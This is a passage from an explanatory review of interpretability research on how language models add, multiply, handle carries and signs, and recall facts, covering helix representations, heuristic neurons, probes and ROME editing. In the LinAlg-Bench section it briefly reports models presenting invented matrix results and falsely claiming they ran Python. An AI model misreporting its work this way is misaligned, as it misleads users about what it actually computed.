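The model also used addition to give the year for a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. Five features from the simple sums reappeared in the graph for this citation, along with features for journals founded around 1960. When the team replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

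The idea that the model memorises whole sums does not predict this result. If the model had instead memorised that volume 36 came out in 1995, changing an addition feature should not have moved the year to one ending in 8. The result comes from a single citation, and Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

### A collection of rules of thumb

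A graph of one sum can't show whether a model has a general method for addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for a general method for arithmetic in four open models and concluded that there was none (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They used activation patching to find the neurons that matter most for arithmetic. In the second half of Llama 3 8B's layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

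The researchers then checked which sums activated each neuron. For "226 − 68 =", one relevant neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, or to a certain remainder after division. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the top answer. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

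To test this, the researchers took sums that the model got right and switched off the neurons whose rules applied to each sum. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. They also compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, and found that the wrong answers had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right number. Llama's mistakes therefore seem to come from applicable rules giving too little support to the right number, rather than from missing rules.

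The researchers chose the types of rule themselves by looking at activity patterns, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Studying neurons one at a time may also make a single method look like a collection of unrelated rules, because it can miss how the neurons work together.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark think there is a single method, and their account begins with how a model represents numbers. They fit the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ with a generalised helix:

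$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ maps the nine quantities into the residual stream. The first quantity grows linearly with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 share the same position, so the position gives the last digit.

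Adding two numbers then means adding angles, which is why Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the "Clock" algorithm. Each unit is worth 36° on the circle with period 10 and 3.6° on the circle with period 100. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

$$\text{period 10:}\quad 216^\circ + 324^\circ = 540^\circ \equiv 180^\circ \ \rightarrow\ 5$$

$$\text{period 100:}\quad 129.6^\circ + 212.4^\circ = 342^\circ \ \rightarrow\ 95$$

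To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, researchers replaced the real activity at the token for $a$ with the fitted helix. At the best layer, patching in the real activity raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

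Kantamneni and Tegmark show that a helix for $a+b$ appears in the middle layers, but they don't show how the model builds it from the helices for $a$ and $b$, which is the central step in their account. They suspect that the model uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but they couldn't isolate this computation. The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, which is by far the best of the three models at addition.

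### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It doesn't find the answer by moving round a circle of twelve months, even though it represents the months that way.

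The number 14 appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the team tested for it with activation patching. They copied part of the model's activity after the August question into an unrelated sum, and the model wrote 14. Across all month questions, the model wrote the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never wrote a month. Patching also worked in the other direction. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with "February". Such patches succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

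The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that each group finds the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 on the circle with period 2, and 4 on those with periods 5 and 10. The smaller circles probably help to separate neighbouring numbers, which lie close together on the large ones. Without the two neurons that handle odd and even, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

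Llama often fails on month questions that go beyond a year, such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal activity from wrongly answered month questions into ordinary sums, the model wrote the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. These errors resemble expression failures, since the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

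The team could change the answer by moving the model's position on the circles only after enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size, so other activity in the model probably represents the sum as well. They also studied only one model, which limits the account. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that extra training on month questions sharpens the circles already present in layer 18 of the same model.

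### Where the accounts agree and conflict

These accounts largely describe the same kinds of information. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, as Haiku's last-digit path does, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 gives a rough size. *Close enough?* (2026) cites a 2024 study that had already found this division in other models, with slow waves for the size of an answer and fast waves for remainders. Researchers also broadly agree on where in the model addition happens. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports that in the older GPT-NeoX-20B, attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, MLP layers combine them, and the right answer emerges only in late layers.

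The accounts conflict over whether a model adds whole numbers or separate digits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found different groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In their example, the model is adding 347 + 231 (578), and they replace the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 (773). The model then answers 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. A model that adds digits separately needs a way to carry from one to the next, whereas the circle with period 100 gives both digits of 95 at once. The main experiments left out sums with carries, so they did not test this difference.

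Estimates of how much of a model takes part in addition also differ widely:

| Account | Model | Numbers tested | Neurons involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | Up to 1,000 | About 200 in each later layer |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J | 0 to 99 | 4,587, or 1% of the model's neurons |
| Addition module (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 100 | 28 in one layer |
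| Digit circuits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 100 to 999 | About 60% of each layer studied |

The neuron counts differ partly because the teams tested different numbers and were more or less strict about which neurons to include. Feucht and colleagues think their cut-off left out some neurons with long periods, because the model did worse on large numbers when it had only the 28 they kept. The counts therefore do not show that one model adds with 28 neurons and another needs thousands.

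Researchers also disagree about terminology. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but call them one part of a larger collection of rules, while Baeumel and colleagues see structured, compositional processing. Both descriptions can fit a set of neurons that each detect a remainder, but experiments can test whether the same neurons work on the same sum in different forms.

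In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A core set of neurons mattered in all three formats. When a model got a calculation wrong in symbols but right in words or code, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying that of random neurons corrected almost none.

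That is strong evidence that the three forms share machinery in the model's later layers, but weaker evidence about what caused the failures, because the copied activity may already have contained the answer. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons fell under exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, so their roles were not identical.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits in five models. The models used similar circuits to calculate with digits and with number words, but different circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and to spell out the same expression in words. The circuits for word problems fell in between, though this result is hard to interpret because the models solved only 11 to 37% of those problems. The computation seems to depend more on the task than on the wording, which counts against the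 idea that models recall sums as familiar strings of text.

### What digit tokens change

Most of these experiments used numbers that fit into one token. Llama 3 has a token for every number up to 999, so it must produce 578 in one step. Qwen's models use a separate token for each digit, so they produce 578 in three steps. Developers still differ on how to split numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's recent open models and newer Llama versions among those that use tokens of up to three digits.

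Tokens of this kind caused trouble in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which split long numbers into threes from the left. Singh and Strouse give the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, in which the groups do not line up:

| | Split from the left | Split by commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

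Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the improvement did not depend on the familiar look of commas. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, so the larger number of tokens does not explain the improvement either. Without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the answer had more digits than either number. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. Errors this regular suggest that the model uses a systematic procedure, which the grouping disrupts, rather than a vague memory of similar sums.

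The tokenization explanation works better for addition than for letter counting, because regrouping the same digits removed most of the addition errors. However, *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that newer commercial models still misalign long numbers, at rates that often rise and fall with the number of digits.

Tokenization also affects what a model learns internally. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained on six-digit addition developed the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 when each token held three digits, but not when a single token held all six.

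In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that the tokens a model writes matter more than those it reads. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition and varied the input and output tokens separately. Models that wrote one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote the whole number at once did not. At the equals sign, probes could recover all three digits of the sum from the models that wrote whole numbers, but only the digit to be written first from the models that wrote single digits. A model that writes digit by digit may therefore not have computed the whole sum when it begins to answer.

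Their accuracy figures suggest that how the models read the numbers matters too. Among the best versions of each model, those that read and wrote whole numbers scored 85.3%, while those that read digits and wrote whole numbers scored 98.9%. The models also wrote their answers units first, which makes addition easier because each digit depends only on digits already available. Ordinary models write the highest digit first, so they have to allow for carries from digits they haven't written yet.

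### Calculation or lookup?

The memorisation explanation is right about the smallest steps. Haiku has something like a table of one-digit sums, and Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons they studied as memorised rules. But a pupil who adds 36 and 59 on paper also recalls that 6 and 9 make 15. The pupil is still calculating, because a few reusable steps combine to give an answer the pupil has not memorised. The models calculate in the same sense, since they use the same components for many sums and for working out months and journal dates.

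Language models do not calculate in the strict sense of following a procedure that is guaranteed to work for every pair of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gets 2% of two-digit sums wrong. Its answer depends on many partial signals, which sometimes add up to too little support for the right token.

The evidence from Haiku suggests that it doesn't carry the one in two-digit sums, but transformers can learn to carry. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes small models trained only on arithmetic as adding digits, making a carry and using it in separate steps. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit carry signal in a small multiplication model, and suggests that large models lack a systematic method because their training text never forced them to learn one. Even so, *The Shape of Addition* (2026)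 found traces of the incoming carry in a large language model adding several long numbers.

The memorisation explanation also predicts that models get common sums right and rare ones wrong, which these experiments largely don't test. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied did worse on larger numbers, which are probably rarer in text but may also be harder to place precisely on a circle. To separate these possible causes, researchers would need to compare sums of similar size that appear in the training text at very different rates.

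## Where arithmetic goes wrong: carries, multiplication and signs

Researchers who have examined thousands of wrong answers from language models find that a few steps of a calculation cause most of the errors. When a chatbot gets a sum wrong, people often say that language models can't do maths and just write digits that look plausible. If that were true, the wrong digits should turn up more or less anywhere in an answer.

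In *AI-rithmetic*, researchers at Google asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers and write only the answer. They set 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without a code tool got worse as the numbers grew. One kind of mistake was misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns. Another was a wrong carry, in which the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to exactly 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to exactly 10. Together, these two kinds accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

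Guessing doesn't explain why these errors cluster next to columns that add up to 9 or 10. A digit that is one too high or too low does look plausible, which fits the guessing explanation, but a wrong carry would look just as plausible next to a column that adds up to 4 or 15.

### Carries near a whole number

*The Shape of Addition* offers an explanation based on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers, which the researchers gave to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Since the model writes the highest digit first, it has to anticipate what the columns further right will add to each digit. The paper calls their combined contribution the carry potential:

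$$\Phi_p = \frac{r_{p+1}}{10} + \frac{r_{p+2}}{100} + \frac{r_{p+3}}{1000} + \ldots$$

Here $p$ is the position of the digit the model is about to write, and $r_{p+1}$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right. The true carry is the carry potential rounded down to a whole number.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the hundreds digit is 6, and the full answer is 651.

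Suppose the model estimates the carry potential only roughly. An estimate of 1.45 or 1.60 would still round down to 1, so the error wouldn't change the answer. But in 142 + 382 + 174, the carry potential is 1.98. An estimate of 2.01 would round down to 2, and the model would write 7 in the hundreds place instead of 6. A small error therefore matters only when the carry potential is close to a whole number.

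The measured error rates follow this pattern: they are lowest when the carry potential is about halfway between two whole numbers and rise steeply near 1 and 2. The researchers modelled the errors in the estimate as bell-shaped random noise. The best fit had a standard deviation of about 0.05 and an $R^2$ of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect fit. With that much noise, a carry potential of 1.51 would almost never produce an error, while one of 1.98 would produce an error about a third of the time. The standard deviation grew to 0.12 with four numbers to add and 0.25 with five.

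"Noise" here describes how the model's imprecision varies from one sum to the next. The word is slightly misleading, because the researchers always took the model's most probable token, so the same sum should give the same answer every time. They inferred the size of the noise from the wrong answers rather than measuring it inside the model, and they fitted the curve only to digits that were off by one.

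The borderline columns in the Google study are the same cases. When two numbers are added and a column sums to 9 or 10, including any carry into it, the carry potential at the next digit lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Much larger commercial models therefore make errors where this account predicts, although nobody has looked for the mechanism inside those models.

To find out which part of the calculation fails, the researchers trained one probe to read the column sum from Qwen's internal activity and another to read the carry potential, then computed each digit from the two readings. These digits were correct 86.7% of the time, about as often as the model's own. When the researchers supplied the true carry and kept the probe's column sum, accuracy rose to 96.0%, which eliminated about 70% of the errors. Supplying the true column sum and keeping the probe's carry raised accuracy only to 90.5%,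 which eliminated less than 30%.

Some of that difference may come from the probes, though. A probe that chose directly between carries of 0, 1 and 2 was right 96.8% of the time, while the probe for the carry potential was right only 92.1% after rounding. The model may therefore hold more accurate information about carries than this test suggests.

### Looking one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue instead that models get carries wrong because they take only the next column into account. In 147 + 255, the tens column adds up to 9, so whether it produces a carry depends on the units. A model that ignores the units has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Probes support this idea. While Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B were writing the first digit of a three-digit answer, probes could identify the last digit less than 24% of the time.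 Both models also made most of their first-digit errors on sums where the tens column adds up to 9.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model following this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, which is close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and above Mistral's 94.6%. But their calculation treats all 19 column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 a tenth of the time, so a model that guessed with even odds in those cases would be right 95% of the time. Gemma does better than that, so it probably uses some information about the units.

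The two accounts make different predictions for a sum such as 140 + 250. The tens column adds up to 9, so under the first account, a model that looks one column ahead would have to guess whether to carry. Under the second, the carry potential is 0.90, and a model with the noise fitted to Qwen would make an error about 2% of the time. The teams studied different models, so each account may be right for the models it was based on.

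### Probes that detect a wrong sum

A probe might detect a model's arithmetic errors if it can read the right digit from the model even when the model writes the wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 800 additions of three-digit numbers, chosen so that the model got about half of them wrong. Several types of probe could read the correct first digit more than 90% of the time. Even if such a probe made no mistakes on the sums the model got right, it must have found the correct digit in roughly 80% of the others.

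These errors may not be the expression failures they look like, because the probe might have done the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly. A probe that could add should have been able to give the answer there, but probes could read it reliably only in much later layers. The team concludes that the probes probably sharpen partial, noisy information about the answer. *The Shape of Addition* similarly reports that the model's internal activity during an error lies between two neighbouring digits. So even when a probe can read the right answer, the model may not have settled on it and then discarded it.

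Sun and colleagues then trained detectors to predict whether the model's first digit would be wrong. Most were right over 90% of the time, and detectors trained on plain sums were still right over 80% of the time when the model wrote out solutions to word problems. Correcting the errors was harder. When the team prompted the model again at steps the detectors flagged, it corrected at most 11% of the wrong steps, though it didn't change any right ones to wrong. In *The Shape of Addition*, the same method corrected less than 0.1% of Qwen3-4B's errors. Overwriting a digit whenever it conflicted with the probes' readings worked better, raising accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%.

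Some of the imprecision may already be present in the vectors that models assign to number tokens. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) examined these vectors, which mostly follow a regular wave pattern. Poor fits to the pattern explained some of the arithmetic errors, and moving the vectors closer to it improved accuracy.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

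Multiplication involves more carrying than addition, and the carries are larger. When a model multiplies two four-digit numbers, a digit in the middle of the answer depends on up to four products in its own column and on everything carried from the columns to its right. The carry into a column can be as large as 30.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on such problems. With ordinary training, a two-layer model got about 80% of the digits right but less than 1% of the whole answers. It learned the digits at both ends but never those in the middle. A model with 12 layers did no better.

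The same two-layer model reached 100% accuracy when the team first included the written working in the training examples and then removed it bit by bit, until the model had to answer directly. Attention heads in the first layer gathered pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions, and heads in the second layer collected what each digit of the answer needed. The team also trained a model without written working but with the extra task of predicting the running total at each digit, and it reached 99%. Two layers were enough once training guided the model to a suitable method, so the model's size was not the obstacle.

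The layout of the digits can matter just as much. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports that a small transformer got 1% of such products right in a single run without spaces between the digits, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with spaces. The researchers suggest that each space gives the model a position used only to work out the next digit. Copying the activity at one of these positions into another problem could make the model answer as if the carry had changed. The mistakes that remained with spaces were nearly always off by one and mostly in the middle digits.

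Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, where a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the difficulty comes instead from writing the problem in a line and solving it with a transformer. Wei arranged binary numbers in a grid and trained a program that repeatedly updates each cell from its immediate neighbours. The program had 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, yet it multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without a mistake in the tests.

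But Wei's grid already contains the product of every pair of digits, and the training supplied the correct next state at every step. The experiment shows that long multiplication can be done in small local steps, but not that a transformer can easily find the answer in a single pass. The transformers that Wei tried on the same grid failed on longer numbers. Both papers can be right, because Bai and colleagues studied the dependencies that arise when a transformer processes digits in a line.

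### Wrong digits with the right parity

*Close enough?* tested whether the noise account of carries also applies to multiplication, since multiplying by hand ends in adding up columns. Its 16,991 problems ranged from single digits to a three-digit number times a four-digit one. The account failed for Qwen3.5-2B on pairs of two-digit numbers. The best-fitting curve had an $R^2$ of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than a flat line would. One possible reason is that the carry potential gets much larger in multiplication, reaching 17 for 99 × 99.

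Of the 3,542 wrong digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote in the tens column, 92.7% had the right parity, meaning that the model replaced an odd digit with another odd one or an even digit with another even one. For 47 × 36 = 1692, such an error would be 1672 rather than 1682. Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so choosing among them at random would preserve it 44.4% of the time. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

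| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity (%) | Whole answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0 | 28.8 |

The researchers suggest that Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate for a pattern to appear, but this is not very convincing. Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 26.5% of the time, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the correct parity. In the highest columns of the longest answers, its errors were mostly off by one, which looks more like a carrying problem. Its wrong answers missed the correct product by only 1.1% on average.

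A model could preserve parity like this if it stored whether a digit is odd or even separately from its other information about the digit. Bai and colleagues found something like this in their successful multiplier, which represented the ten digits as the corners of two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. But *Close enough?* examined only the models' answers, so this explanation of the pattern in Qwen is still a hypothesis. Representing parity also can't be enough to produce the pattern. Llama 3.1 has neurons for odd and even numbers that it uses in addition, yet its smaller relative in the table shows no such pattern in multiplication.

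*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports improved accuracy after steering the activity behind wrong products and quotients towards the wave pattern expected for the correct result. Because this method requires knowing the correct result in advance, it can test an explanation of the errors but can't correct a model in use.

### One wrong sign in a long calculation

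A model may work out the intermediate results of a longer calculation internally, without writing them down. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, used the logit lens on short expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the intermediate result is 9. In 63.6% of 4,401 expressions that Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly, the intermediate result appeared as the leading token in a middle or late layer. The researchers did not examine wrong answers.

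In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026) collected errors from longer written calculations. They gave ten models 660 problems about matrices, which are square grids of numbers, and asked them to show their working and use no tools. An automated procedure then found the first mistake in each of 1,156 wrong answers. With three-by-three matrices, a third of the failures began with a wrong plus or minus sign. The rate varied greatly between models, and Gemini made no sign errors.

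With five-by-five matrices, the most common failure was confabulation, at 47%. The models typically set up the problem correctly, remarked that it was complex, and then presented an invented result, often claiming to have got it by running Python. The guessing explanation fits these cases quite well, although some of the guesses were constrained. In 9 of 20 invented sets of eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix), the sum was correct.

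In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the same researchers, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), then looked for the origin of sign errors inside five open models. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B calculated a determinant, a single number derived from a matrix, as 323 instead of 83. It had written one minus where a plus belonged, and every later step was correct. The method it used adds and subtracts terms in a fixed pattern, so the right sign depends only on a term's position. The researchers also studied integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign with each use.

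The team preregistered its predictions and the criteria for success. It used 1,000 cases to choose layers and directions, then scored its predictions on 2,253 new ones. Of 29 scored predictions, 23 met their criteria.

For each case, the team fed a model its own solution up to the crucial sign and used the logit lens to see which sign was ahead at each layer. In 70 to 100% of the clear errors, depending on the model and task, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The wrong sign had little or no lead in the middle layers, so the model was not carrying forward an early mistake. MLP layers contributed most to the wrong sign's lead, and right signs mostly formed just as late.

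Some late layers in Qwen push towards a minus whichever sign is correct, and another layer usually counteracts them. In Llama, the last layer strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. Across all the models, the team found 1,037 errors at a written minus and 491 at a written plus. The researchers suspect that this bias comes from written mathematics, which puts a sign on negative results ("−67") but not on positive ones, though they have not checked the training text. If they are right, the popular idea that a model just predicts the next word is partly true here, because a common symbol would be displacing the correct one.

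### Finding the cause without being able to fix it

Agarwal and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity that stands for "minus" and subtracted it at the late layers they had identified. The table shows the percentage of minus signs that changed to plus when they subtracted it at the highest strength.

| Model | Minus signs in errors, determinants | Minus signs in errors, integration by parts | Right minus signs, determinants |
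|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39 | 54 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34 | 76 | 63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 81 | 95 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28 | 37 | 42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs, so the effect in the first four models is specific to the minus direction. But the last column shows that subtracting the minus direction removed correct minus signs even more often than those in the determinant errors, so it doesn't repair the models' mathematics. The direction represents "minus", but not whether a minus is correct.

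In Microsoft's Phi-4, the same intervention did almost nothing, although the wrong sign emerged late in 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration-by-parts errors. About 15 late layers contribute to the sign in Phi-4, so weakening a few of them makes little difference. In the determinant errors, the sign it wrote also led the alternative by a median of 17.8 logits, which makes it roughly 50 million times as probable. The team predicted this result after seeing it in the first 1,000 cases.

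Phi-4 shows that a failed intervention doesn't prove researchers chose the wrong place in a model, although they often treat a successful one as confirmation that they chose the right place. These results also concern a single token. When the intervention was strong, the models often failed to finish a full solution with a readable answer, so the team could not measure how many problems the intervention would have solved.

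### Errors in sums and research mathematics

Before it turns to multiplication errors, *Close enough?* notes that in 2026 AI systems resolved some of the conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A person would need reliable arithmetic to do such work, but a language model can do it without. This is partly because the addition and multiplication experiments made models answer at once, whereas systems for research mathematics can reason at length, run programs and check their results.

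Even in the error studies, models did much better when they could run code or write out their steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far more accurately when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or miscopying the result. The small transformer that needed spaces to multiply reached 100% accuracy when it wrote out its steps.

Without such aids, rare mistakes add up. *AI-rithmetic* found that some models' errors at borderline carries were largely independent of one another. If a model gets each such carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability

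$$(1-p)^n$$

If the model got 1% of borderline carries wrong, it would get 86% of sums right when each had 15 such carries, which is typical of numbers with 75 digits. Errors accumulate in the same way in any long chain of unchecked steps. A program or a proof checker helps because it catches a mistake before later steps build on it. Written reasoning alone is not always enough. In the matrix problems, even OpenAI's o1, a model designed to reason before answering, almost never found the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix.

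The error studies can therefore identify steps at which a model is likely to fail when nothing checks its work. They can't show how often the leading models of late 2026 make such mistakes, because the commercial models they tested are older and the models whose internals they examined are older or much smaller. They also give little reason to assume that the same mechanism operates in every model, since the parity pattern appeared in only one model family and Phi-4 barely responded to an intervention that worked in four other models.

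## How facts are recalled, and why recall fails

A model can calculate 36 + 59, but it has to learn from its training text that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. When a model names the wrong band, the fault may lie in what it contains, but experiments on recall show that a model can also contain the right fact and fail to produce it. Three folk explanations consider only the first possibility. Some people picture a store of facts in which that entry is missing or mistaken, others picture a blurred copy of the web that has lost its finer details, and others assume that the training text was wrong.

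### The search for a store

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They ran each prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model tended to lose the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Meng and colleagues then repeated the noisy run with one piece of internal activity restored to its normal value, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

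$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one piece restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention layers recovered only 1.6.

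Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model work like a table of keys and values. In their account, the subject's name produces a key $k$, and multiplying $k$ by a weight matrix $W$ gives a value $v$ that contains what the model has learned about the subject. The same matrix holds many facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified version, in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another stands for "in San Francisco", and a single large weight between them records the fact.

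If that is right, a researcher should be able to rewrite one fact by changing one matrix. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the team computed its key $k_*$, searched for a value $v_*$ that made the model write "Paris", and altered the matrix so that the key led to the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Here $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one, and $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which limits the edit's effect on other facts. The method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing. On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. This is the best evidence for the store explanation, because it shows researchers can look up a fact and overwrite it like a stored entry.

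### From a name to an answer

Causal tracing shows where information about a fact matters, but not how the model gets from the name to the answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this in GPT-2 and GPT-J with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". It used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which that model had completed correctly, and found three steps.

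In the early layers, MLPs add attributes of the subject to the representation of the last token in its name. When the team decoded GPT-2's residual stream after "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at that position were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", the name comes before "is owned by", and the model's processing at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. The model therefore gathers what it has learned about Beats Music before it has any information about the question.

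Next, attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to pick the matching attribute from the subject's token. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking the last token's attention to certain other tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45%.

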